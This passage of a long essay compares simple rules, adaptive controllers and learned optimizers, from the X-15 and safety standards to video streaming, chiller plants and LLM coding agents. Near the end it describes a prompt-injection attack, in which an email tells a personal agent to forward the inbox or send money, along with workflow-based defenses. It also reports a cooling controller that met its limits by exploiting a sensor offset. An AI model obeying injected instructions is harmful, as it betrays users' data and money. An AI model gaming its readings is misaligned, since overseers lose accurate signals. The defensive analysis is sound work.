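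In the example, a cap of 10 would prevent the instability, but engineers could choose it confidently only if they knew something about the lag they had left out, because a slower motor would have a lower safe limit. The theorem also guarantees only that the errors stay finite, and a finite error may still be too large for an aircraft near the ground. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), guarantees generally stop covering all starting conditions once designers allow for unmodeled dynamics and limits on the machine's state and inputs. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems had remained an open problem since the early 1980s.

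Some engineers think these methods would have saved the X-15. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, spun and crashed. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the same flight. This controller combined a conventional controller, tuned for many flight conditions, with an adaptive part that ignored errors caused by surfaces reaching their limits. Ignoring those errors addresses the type of saturation that had made the MH-96 adapt incorrectly.

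Dydek and colleagues concluded that all 200 or so flights would have been safe with modern controllers, but their simulation can't support that conclusion. They simulated a tail surface that lost most of its effect, whereas NASA's investigators described electrical noise that lowered the gains and switched off the reaction-control rockets. The simulated aircraft was controlled only by its engine, tail surfaces and rudder, so the simulation could not reproduce the way Adams lost those rockets. The new controller has therefore been shown to survive a different failure from the one that began the accident.

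### What the rules allow

The rules for adaptive components differ between industries, but they generally turn on whether somebody can examine a change before it takes effect.

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. It ranks safety functions in four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 requires a rate of dangerous failures between one per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, while level 4 requires a rate between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. The software part of the 2010 edition lists techniques and grades each one for every level. One of them is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning AI that responds to faults as they arise. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at level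 1 and grades it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Engineers may still use it at those levels if they explain why and the safety assessor agrees.

The same list gives identical grades to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself on the remaining hardware after a failure. Dynamic reconfiguration involves no AI, so the committee apparently objected to unplanned changes in a running safety system. The entry on AI also dates from the first edition in the late 1990s, well before modern machine learning, and comes with no failure statistics.

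In civil aviation, the usual standard for onboard software is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Developers must also show that the program will finish its work in the time available.

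A hand-written adaptive rule can meet many of these demands. For example, engineers can require that the gain stay between 2 and 10 and change by no more than 1 per second, then test that it does. Meeting them is harder with a trained neural network, even if nobody changes it again, because the individual numbers inside it do not correspond to requirements. If the network keeps learning, its test results also go out of date.

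The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Engineers can assess a learned system as it stands at approval, but a learning system keeps changing and so needs assurance throughout its use. The FAA proposes to begin with learned systems in less critical roles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained before use, and in late 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications. As of 2026, neither authority has a general method for approving an aircraft component that keeps learning in service.

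Aviation authorities accept the results of heavy optimization. The developers of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, used a computer to calculate the expected penalty for each possible warning in an enormous number of situations. The aircraft carries the resulting table and looks up warnings in it, much like the compiled predictive controllers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI-based medical software it had authorized was typically locked. Manufacturers wanted to improve their models without a new application each time, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

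1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For instance, a company whose software finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Its protocol would specify the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version passes, the company can release it without applying again, but it has to seek approval for a change outside the plan. The guidance also allows updates that software carries out automatically, although the manufacturer must explain how it will check them.

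The number of authorized medical devices that adapt in use is unknown, because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025, does not record which of them change after release. The number also depends on whether adapting includes adjusting settings without retraining a model, as some authorized devices do. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2022, predicts the wearer's blood sugar an hour ahead and revises its insulin delivery every five minutes. It also updates its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs each time they fit a new pump. Its algorithm is a form of model predictive control, so it is an adaptive embedded optimizer by the test for internal search, and the device's failure could kill someone. However, the algorithm's updating rule is fixed, so the FDA could assess in advance how the settings might change.

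### Simpler systems in reserve

If the Omnipod stops receiving glucose readings, it switches to a simpler mode that delivers insulin at a steady rate, never above the one programmed for manual use. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the general method. It resembles the self-driving system with a monitor and a fallback channel, but the fallback is simple enough to verify, and the monitor must switch to it before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The standards body ASTM has since published F3269, a practice that applies this method to aircraft functions too complex to verify by ordinary means.

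NASA used such an arrangement when it tested adaptive controllers on an F/A-18 fighter, which could return to its standard control software if the experiment went wrong. NASA restricted adaptation more directly in its Space Launch System rocket, first flown in 2022. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive component can change that controller's overall gain only within preset limits. Jeb Orr, who took part in the reinvestigation of the X-15 accident, helped design this control system.

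These arrangements work only against failures that the reserve system or the limits were designed to handle. The MH-96 also had a backup, a set of fixed-gain channels that ran alongside the adaptive ones so that the aircraft would remain controllable if the adaptive circuits failed. Because they ran in parallel, the fixed channels kept the total gain from falling too low but did not stop it from rising too high, as it did in the final dive. The monitoring could also make matters worse. During the spin, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope responded to the fast rotation by cutting off a working one, which disabled the yaw damper about ten seconds after the spin began.

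A reserve controller also needs a safe action that it can always take. A pump can deliver a modest dose and an aircraft can revert to familiar control laws. An equivalent is harder to identify for an AI agent halfway through reorganizing a company's accounts, since stopping might leave the records worse off than finishing would.

### Risk, missing methods or habit

Regulators are cautious about adaptive components but have few measurements of their risk. The X-15 had one fatal accident, which had several causes. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a certain type of failure was possible but did not estimate how often it would occur in practice. The rules also limit further evidence, because a component barred from service builds up no record of safe or unsafe use.

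Habit probably explains some of the caution. IEC 61508 kept its "not recommended" grade for artificial intelligence from one edition to the next, while the meaning of the term changed almost completely. Certification also favors designs that assessors have seen before, and a manufacturer may choose a familiar technique rather than justify an unusual one.

The lack of methods explains more of the pattern than any objection to adaptation itself. Regulators have cleared an insulin pump that updates its own settings and approved plans for retraining a diagnostic model, which they would have little reason to do if they objected to adaptation as such. In both cases somebody could state the permitted changes beforehand and test them. Regulators have so far put off the question of systems for which nobody can do this, such as a flight controller that keeps learning. Rohrs's result gives them a technical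 reason to wait, because a stability proof is only as reliable as its account of what the designers left out of their model.

This supports the engineering reply's premise that embedded optimizers are hard to test and trust, but mainly when they also change while in use. The MH-96 used a hand-written rule that did no searching, yet it could still change into a state its designers had not planned for.

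## Field comparisons of simple rules with learned controllers

Aircraft controllers that keep learning have almost no service record, but there is a much better record from video streaming. A bad decision there only blurs or freezes a viewer's picture, so engineers can test new controllers on the public. Yan, Ayers and colleagues did this in *Learning in situ* (2020), using Puffer, a free Stanford website that streams live television. Over about eight months of 2019, they randomly assigned each visit to one of five algorithms without telling viewers which one they had.

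### How the algorithms choose picture quality

A streaming service cuts a program into short chunks and compresses each chunk to several sizes. Puffer's chunks last about two seconds and come in ten versions. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive. A buffer holds up to 15 seconds of video, and if it empties, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives. The algorithm has to pick a version of each chunk without knowing how fast the connection will be.

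The simple rule, called BBA, uses only the buffer level and does no forecasting or planning. The fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk it permits, and within that limit it sends the version with the best picture quality.

MPC-HM is a predictive controller that estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks. RobustMPC-HM does the same with a more pessimistic estimate.

Pensieve is a neural network that picks the version directly. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network makes choices over a simulated connection, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring choices more likely.

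Fugu, the Puffer team's own design, keeps the predictive controller but gives it a better forecast. A neural network predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, as a set of probabilities. The planner then looks five chunks ahead for the sequence with the highest expected total score, where each chunk scores

Q − λ|Q − Q′| − μ × max(T − B, 0)

Q is the chunk's picture quality, Q′ is the previous chunk's quality, T is the arrival time and B is the number of seconds in the buffer. The team set λ to 1 and μ to 100, so a frozen picture carries a very large penalty.

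Suppose the last chunk had a quality of 16 and the buffer holds three seconds of video. A large version of the next chunk, with a quality of 17, usually arrives in two seconds, but one time in ten it takes four and freezes the picture for a second. Fugu subtracts 1 for the change in quality and 10 for the risk of a freeze, which gives an expected score of 17 − 1 − 10 = 6. A small version with a quality of 15 always arrives in time and scores 15 − 1 = 14, so Fugu sends the small one. If the predictor gave only the most likely time, Fugu would subtract nothing for a freeze, score the large version at 16 and send it. When the researchers tested such a predictor with real viewers, the share of time spent frozen was about five times as high.

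| Algorithm | Time frozen | Picture quality (higher is better) | Variation in quality (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

These results cover 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing, but they are noisy because only about 4% of the streams froze. Even with at least two and a half years of video per algorithm, the 95% margin of error on the time frozen was between 13% and 21% of the measured value. Pensieve froze slightly less than BBA, but the difference is within that margin, and its picture was worse. Fugu froze for about a third less time than BBA, which saves a viewer roughly two seconds per hour, and its picture was slightly better.

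The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve. The researchers couldn't change its goal from sending more data to showing a better picture, and the other four algorithms received information about picture quality that Pensieve did not. The researchers had also designed Fugu. An earlier version of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), with results from a slightly shorter period, found that Pensieve froze less than BBA on slow connections, but its picture quality was considerably lower.

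The trial only partly supports the engineering reply. The simple rule performed about as well as ordinary predictive control and Pensieve, a learned controller whose network chooses without any explicit search. But Fugu, the algorithm that beat the simple rule, compares possible plans at run time, so it is an embedded optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' test.

### Why the simulator misled

Pensieve's developers had reported gains of 12% to 25%, mostly on simulated connections. The Puffer team built a similar test, in which automated browsers watched a ten-minute clip while software varied the connection to match recorded speeds. In this test, Pensieve's video froze least, MPC-HM had the best picture, and nearly every algorithm looked like a reasonable compromise between smooth playback and picture quality. The team trained a copy of Fugu's predictor on data from this simulation, and with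 real viewers that copy performed far worse than every other algorithm.

When the researchers retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers, the results hardly changed. A recording shows how quickly a connection carried the chunks actually sent, and chunks of a different size would have traveled at a different speed.

Fugu avoids the problem because its network learns only to predict. Every chunk that Puffer sends provides a correct answer within seconds, whichever algorithm chose it. Training a network to decide requires information about what would have happened after a different choice, which must come from a simulator or from experiments on real viewers. Experiments on viewers are very slow. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of streamed video, or more than 30 million chunks, to tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%,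 and reinforcement learning depends on detecting the effects of much smaller changes.

This limits what follows from Gwern's near-proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. A neural network could in principle reproduce BBA's rule exactly, so the best possible network can't be worse than BBA. Pensieve's training did not find that network, and the failure did not show in its simulator scores.

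Pensieve's developers also tested a similar scheme on 30 million streams at Facebook. It sent 1.6% more data per second than the default algorithm Facebook already used at scale, a small improvement, but had no detectable effect on freezing.

Later Puffer data bear on whether a controller needs to keep learning. Fugu's developers retrained its predictor every night and compared it with a copy frozen in February 2019. At first they found no difference. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut the time video spent stalled by 4.17%. At the stall rates in the 2019 trial, that cut is about a fifth of a second per hour. A frozen model would have kept nearly all the benefit, and its test results would have stayed valid.

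Researchers have recently tried a different combination, in which a language model revises the rules for choosing picture quality and the revised rules run as ordinary code. *ReForge* (2026) describes tests of such rules in a simulator and then in a real video player. The player's connection was still artificial, because software on the same machine limited its speed but added no delay or data loss. Puffer's results suggest waiting for a trial with live viewers before judging how well these rules work.

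### Cooling buildings

Learned control has done better in cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a system called BCOOLER at two sites, run with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. One site was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The other was a university's plant of chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool the water used for air conditioning.

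The baseline was Trane's own set of rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing target temperatures. Engineers had tuned these rules before the trial, so BCOOLER faced a better opponent than it would in an average building. Every five minutes, BCOOLER did the following:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of up to 12 settings, all within fixed limits, such as 40 to 52°F for a chiller's water.
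2. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and how it would affect 24 readings that the building's managers wanted to keep within bounds.
3. It discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break those bounds.
4. It ranked the rest by predicted energy use plus a penalty for disagreement among the networks, and usually sent the best one to the plant.

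The penalty guards against the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick options whose estimates are too optimistic. If the networks' predictions for a familiar combination average 500 kW and differ by about 10 kW, the combination scores 510. An unusual combination with an average of 490 kW and a spread of 30 kW scores 520, so BCOOLER picks the familiar one even though its predicted power use is higher. About 5% of the time, BCOOLER instead favored promising but uncertain combinations, to learn more about them.

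BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building, and it kept readings within bounds about as reliably as the rules did.

The savings over a full year are less certain. Savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low, and both trials took place between seasons. The savings at one site also grew during the trial, which might reflect better predictions, milder weather or the team's software fixes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two trials as live experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

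Google had earlier used a similar algorithm in its own data centers, where cooling demand is steadier. In 2018 it announced average savings of about 30%, in a company statement rather than a published trial. The same survey does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public source shows that it was not predictive control. This distinction matters little here, because BCOOLER itself predicts the effects of many actions and picks the best, much as a predictive controller does.

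BCOOLER is therefore a strong counterexample to any claim that embedded optimizers don't work in practice. It has all three features that make a component hard to trust: opaque networks, search at run time, and daily retraining. Its developers coped by leaving most of the plant's existing protection in place. The building-management system checked every command. If BCOOLER broke a bound by too much, or found no permissible combination, control went back to Trane's rules, and only a person could switch BCOOLER on again. Either company could turn it off at any time.

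The work needed to get this far supports the reply's premise about cost. Data recorded under Trane's rules were poor for training, because the rules had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions. Networks trained on these data learned to ignore the settings. Luo and colleagues had to write dozens of tests to check whether a network's predictions fit basic facts about the plant, such as that running too many chillers wastes energy when demand is low. For some relationships, they got better results by training only on data from BCOOLER's own experiments, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules. They concluded that no off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning algorithm would have worked.

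BCOOLER also found ways to save energy that its developers had not planned. At one site, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and warmer water saved energy. A chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of exactly 45°F in the pipe. This was useful if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but if the main pipe's sensor was wrong, the water would have been warmer than the managers wanted even though the readings met every limit.

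### A short program from a powerful search

Fugu and BCOOLER search while they work, whereas the AI system AlphaEvolve searches before anyone deploys the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it improves a program:

1. An engineer supplies a first version, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it.
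2. AlphaEvolve shows language models some earlier programs with their scores.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program, and AlphaEvolve stores promising versions for use in later rounds.

This cycle can produce thousands of candidates, and the engineer keeps the best program. One of the first uses was in Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A poor assignment wastes capacity. If it fills a machine's processors but leaves half the memory free, no other job can use that memory. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

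The developers preferred code to a learned policy because people can read it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. This matters because every job depends on the system, so an unexplained error could affect the whole fleet. However, the 0.7% is Google's own figure, and it doesn't compare the rule with a learned scheduler.

The rule is an exception to Flint's expectation that a search will return something tangled. AlphaEvolve's language models learned from human-written code, so their proposals tend to resemble human programs. Engineers can also make the search favor understandable designs by having a language model grade properties that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and including the grade in the score.

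A fixed rule can still involve some optimization. A scheduler that scores the available machines for each job and picks the highest-scoring one is comparing options, so it meets the test for internal search. But it looks only one job ahead, and its scoring formula stays the same until an engineer changes it.

Other uses have followed the same pattern. Google Cloud, which now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, says AlphaEvolve made an important routine in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied it to code that lets Google's AI chips calculate with encrypted data. Only programs that gave correct results and ranked near the top went back into the pool. The evaluator could automatically detect routines that were faster but useless because they corrupted the data.

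*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that its researchers mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object rather than construct it directly. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetrical objects, because a short program can describe them, and that a custom search works better for less symmetrical ones. This resembles Soares's argument that a reasoner can be the most compact form of a plan. AlphaEvolve's search for good solutions did return optimizers, but engineers asked for them, gave each a limited computing budget and kept only the object it found.

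### What decided the outcomes

In both field trials, the winning controller combined a learned predictor with an explicit search over a short horizon, within hand-written limits. Neither trial supports a general rule that simple controllers beat learned ones, or the reverse. The features of each task explain more of the results than whether the controller was simple or learned.

The speed of feedback largely determined what the developers could safely leave to learning. A video chunk arrives within seconds, and most of BCOOLER's decisions showed their effects within 15 minutes. Switching off a chiller commits the plant for two hours, so Luo and colleagues gave that decision to handwritten rules in the same plant. The order in which chillers are rotated matters over weeks, and they left it out of the trial.

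Differences between the simulator and the real world hurt the learned controllers most. They ruined the performance of the emulator-trained version of Fugu and probably account for much of Pensieve's disappointing result. BCOOLER learned directly from the plant, without a simulator. AlphaEvolve depends completely on its evaluator, but a company can model its own computers much more accurately than anyone can model the public internet. The scheduling rule's long use in production suggests that the evaluator was accurate enough.

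Learning on a live system is possible only if errors do little harm. BCOOLER could use 5% of its decisions for experiments because a poor setting wastes a little electricity for a few minutes. Nobody would let a flight controller experiment this way with passengers aboard. Controllers that keep learning should have an advantage when conditions drift, but drift hardly mattered on Puffer over three years. It may matter more in buildings, where sensors slip out of calibration and dirt slowly reduces a chiller's efficiency, though the cooling trials were too short to measure the value of daily retraining.

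These conclusions rest on a few cases, and the developers of the winning systems ran the trials or reported the results. A company also has less reason to publish a trial in which its controller performed worse than the old rules.

The cases provide even less evidence about open-ended problems. Each controller had a short list of possible actions and a score that software could calculate, and none could change its own limits. AlphaEvolve's developers say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope, which excludes most of the work of curing a disease. No one could run Puffer's kind of comparison on strategies for founding a company either, because each attempt takes years and no two face the same market.

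Acceptable operation was difficult to specify even for a chiller plant. The managers could easily recognize unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the managers to write 83 constraints, some of which conflicted so badly that BCOOLER had no permissible action left. When that happened, Trane's rules took over and the building stayed cool.

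## Fixed workflows and open-ended agents in AI products

Companies now use language models for broader, messier tasks than streaming video or cooling buildings, such as obtaining insurance approvals, diagnosing computer outages and repairing software. Developers can build such a product as a workflow or as an open-ended agent. In a workflow, developers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out particular steps. In an open-ended agent, the model chooses each step based on the results so far and determines when the job is finished. The same model can often do the same task under either design, so developers' choices between them are a more current test of the engineering reply than bridges or rocket planes.

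### What companies deploy

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied these choices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose systems already had users and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned deployed systems (those in production or in a pilot phase).

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One team's product helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom in how it completes each step, but the overall goals stay fixed. Only one team let its system explore without such limits, in a sealed-off environment where automated tests checked the results.

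The survey supports the same conclusion. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer. Builders also restricted what their systems could do. For example, one system that diagnoses outages can read data from the live service but cannot change anything, so it writes reports for engineers to act on.

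The interviewed teams said they deliberately limited autonomy to keep their products controllable and reliable. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main challenge in development. Their survey is weaker evidence for this than their interviews, because only 29 people ranked the challenges, and the category that 38% of them ranked first combines reliability with speed and the ability to serve more users.

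Some of the unreliability came from suppliers' new models. When a supplier releases one, prompts and tests written for the old model may stop working, so one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. This is the same problem as a component that changes after release. It also helps explain why 14 of the 20 teams used models as supplied, since a team that retrains a model may have to do it again for the next version.

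Among survey respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents to non-agentic solutions. Pan and colleagues use "agent" for any system that combines a model with tools to carry out several steps, which includes most workflows. The alternatives were ordinary software and human workers. The result therefore counts against the idea that builders should stay with conventional programs, but it doesn't show that they prefer open-ended agents to workflows. This makes it weaker evidence against the engineering reply than it seems. Only 39% of teams had compared their system with a non-agentic baseline.

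The sample has other limits. The researchers began with teams they knew and found others through them, mostly in the Americas. They advertised the survey at Berkeley events and through professional networks. Even if the 20 teams had been a random sample, the true share using workflows could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The study also covers only systems that reached users, so it can't show how many teams tried an open-ended design and gave up. Pan and colleagues present their figures as qualitative evidence about a limited period, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

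These data partly support Drexler's claim that recent practice is moving toward his model of bounded tasks, rival proposals and independent critics. Bounded tasks are common, and about half of the respondents who described their evaluation methods use a model to judge outputs. Most deployed systems (59%) combine several models, but the interviewed teams did this mainly to save money, handle speech or cope with upgrades. They did not describe having models compete with one another.

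### Agentless and its successors

Software repair offers a closer comparison, because many teams have tried both designs on the same problems. The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. A system receives an issue and the project's code, and a grader runs tests on its changes.

In 2024 most researchers were building agents for this task. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether agents were necessary, and built a fixed sequence instead:

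1. The model sees the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the most suspicious files. A text search adds others.
2. It sees the headings of the functions in those files and picks some of them, then reads their code and picks the places to edit.
3. It writes several candidate patches.
4. It writes tests that should reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the original code to select the best test.
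5. The program uses this test and the project's existing tests to rank the patches, then submits the top one.

Agentless fixed 96 of 300 problems (32%) at $0.70 each. It outperformed every open-source agent at the time, and OpenAI used the method to demonstrate the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models.

Agentless is arguably an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' test, since it scores several patches and selects the best. But the model never chooses what kind of step comes next, so it cannot, for instance, go back and look in another file because a patch failed.

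Xia and colleagues thought this restriction was an advantage. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and a mistake in an early turn could spoil the later ones. If each turn has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes 30 turns without one about 55% of the time. If it repairs three quarters of its mistakes, it finishes with none unrepaired about 86% of the time. The case for a fixed sequence therefore depends heavily on how well models correct themselves, and Xia and colleagues wrote that the models of 2024 did this badly.

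Pure pipelines have since lost their lead. Martinez and Franch (2025) grouped the public results by system design in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*. The table gives their figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems, as of July 2025, and omits 16 entries whose design they could not determine.

| Design | Entries | Median solved | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no agent | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
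| Fixed workflow, an agent in one stage | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed workflow, several agents in its stages | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Looser workflow, one agent | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Looser workflow, several agents | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| No set workflow, one agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| No set workflow, several agents | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

The 50.8% result came from a later version of Agentless. The best result came from a workflow that people had fixed in advance, with agents working inside its stages, though a single agent with no set workflow scored within two points of it. These differences are weak evidence about design because the entries used different models. Every leading entry from May 2025 onward included a model from Anthropic's Claude 4 series, while the group without agents includes some of the oldest entries.

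Some of the strongest entries do resemble Drexler's proposal. One from ByteDance's TRAE had three different models write patches and a fourth choose among them, and it solved 70.4% of the problems. Tests eliminate many bad patches before anyone has to judge the rest.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) avoided the problem of different models by testing the same three under six harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that supplies it with information, runs its commands and determines when to stop. All three were small models that a company could run on its own hardware, and each was given the same 100 problems under every harness.

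| Harness | Who chooses the next step | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Model | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| OpenHands | Model | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | Model | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | Model, within set phases | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless | Developers | 39 | 23 | 17 |

With every model, the best open-ended agent solved far more problems than Agentless. However, the researchers ran Agentless with only one candidate patch and without its own tests, which removed the stage where it compares patches. The models also suited the agents. Qwen3-Coder-Next's training emphasized long agent tasks and recovery from failed commands, and Devstral-Small's developers worked with the maintainers of OpenHands, the harness it did best with. Builders who choose a fixed pipeline today may have to use models trained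 for open-ended agents.

The results for the agents, which give control to the model, were also very uneven. SWE-agent was one of the two best harnesses for GLM-4.7-Flash, but with Qwen3-Coder-Next it had one of the worst results, solving only 22 problems, 17 fewer than the reduced version of Agentless. The benchmark's annotators expected about nine in ten of the problems to take under an hour to fix, so the trial doesn't show how the designs compare on longer work.

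Agents also tend to cost more. *SGAgent* (2026) presents an agent system that solved 51.3% of an easier-to-run set of SWE-bench problems, and attributes the higher cost to repeated rounds of reasoning, searching and checking. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that failed attempts can use up to four times the resources of successful ones. The cost of a pipeline with a fixed number of steps is more predictable. The amount of text processed per solved problem varied more than twentyfold among the open-ended agents that Zhao and colleagues tested.

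A little freedom at the right step of a fixed workflow can bring much of the benefit of an open-ended agent. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) took a fixed workflow that experts had designed to translate programs and changed how it repaired syntax errors. The model first tried a repair by itself and looked up reference material only if it got stuck, whereas the original workflow always supplied that material. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the share of translations that reached the simulation stage rose from 72.1% to 95.3%, though code that reaches simulation can still be wrong. The paper suggests that the model did better because irrelevant material no longer crowded its input, but it did not test this explanation.

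Commercial products have also moved toward mixed designs. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Code works through set phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification. Codex originally let the model organize the work and relied on the operating system to contain the model, but its developers have since added a planning mode, defined roles for subordinate agents and limits on how agents create further agents. Rombaut found a similar mixture in 13 open-source coding agents. Seven relied mainly on a loop in which the model chooses each action, but 11 of the 13 combined several methods of control.

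Users add their own structure. A research team at Infobip, a communications company with about 900 engineers, divides its work with coding agents into research, planning, task definition and implementation. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* that people do most of their checking in the first two phases, because a mistake there can spread into all the later work. They acknowledge that no established measure shows whether this works better than handing the agent the whole job.

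The record since Agentless therefore counts against a strong version of the engineering reply, which says the model should never choose the next step. It fits a weaker version well, because builders have given models more freedom as the models became better at using it, but mostly within phases, permissions and tests that people set.

### A proposal to replace improvisation

Coding agents usually work on code that people can test before release, but personal assistants often have no testing stage because they make a plan and carry it out within seconds of a request. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) compares such plans to prototypes that a company would never release. It proposes that assistants should mostly run workflows that someone has already designed and tested, including against attacks.

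Their example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. An ordinary agent searches the inbox, extracts the address and dates, and calls a booking tool. It may choose the wrong Bob or mix up two sets of dates. It may also read an email from an attacker telling it to forward the inbox or transfer money. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text the model was only supposed to read changes what it does.

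Existing defenses restrict the agent before it opens any email. A program might read the request and allow only the inbox and the booking tool, which prevents the agent from transferring money. But if Bob put the details in a linked document, the agent can't open it, because nobody knew about the document when the program set the restrictions. The agent may still trust an email from somebody pretending to be Bob.

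Geambasu and colleagues describe what a team with more time might build. A model checks whether each incoming email recommends a place to stay. If it does, and the link leads to a booking site on an approved list, the email program displays a booking button. The user finds Bob's email and clicks the button. An attacker who deceives the model can at worst make a misleading button appear, because the model cannot send money or delete files. The model could still extract the wrong dates, but engineers can test this one step on thousands of emails.

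The design is safer because it does less, which Geambasu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between robustness and generality. Robustness combines reliability in normal use with security under attack, and generality is the range of requests a workflow can serve. A fixed program for booking from one site is very robust but serves few requests. Written instructions that a model interprets afresh each time serve many, but they guarantee little about what the model will do. Programs that use a model only for limited tasks, such as reading dates from an email, fall between the two, as do agents that must follow rules about which tools they may use and in which order.

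The proposed store would spread the cost of this engineering over many users. Suppose an improvised booking goes badly wrong once in 200 requests and a tested workflow once in 2,000, at a cost of $100 each time. The workflow then saves an average of 45 cents per request. If it costs $500 to develop, it pays for itself after about 1,100 requests. A workflow requested only ten times would save less than $5.

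Unusual requests therefore bring back Soares's problem that nobody can prepare for every situation. Geambasu and colleagues offer three ways to handle a request that no single workflow covers. The assistant can refuse or wait until a workflow exists. It can chain several tested workflows, though the combination may be untested. Or it can improvise now while the store develops a workflow for next time. The second and third options serve more requests, but they return planning to the model and bring back much of the risk.

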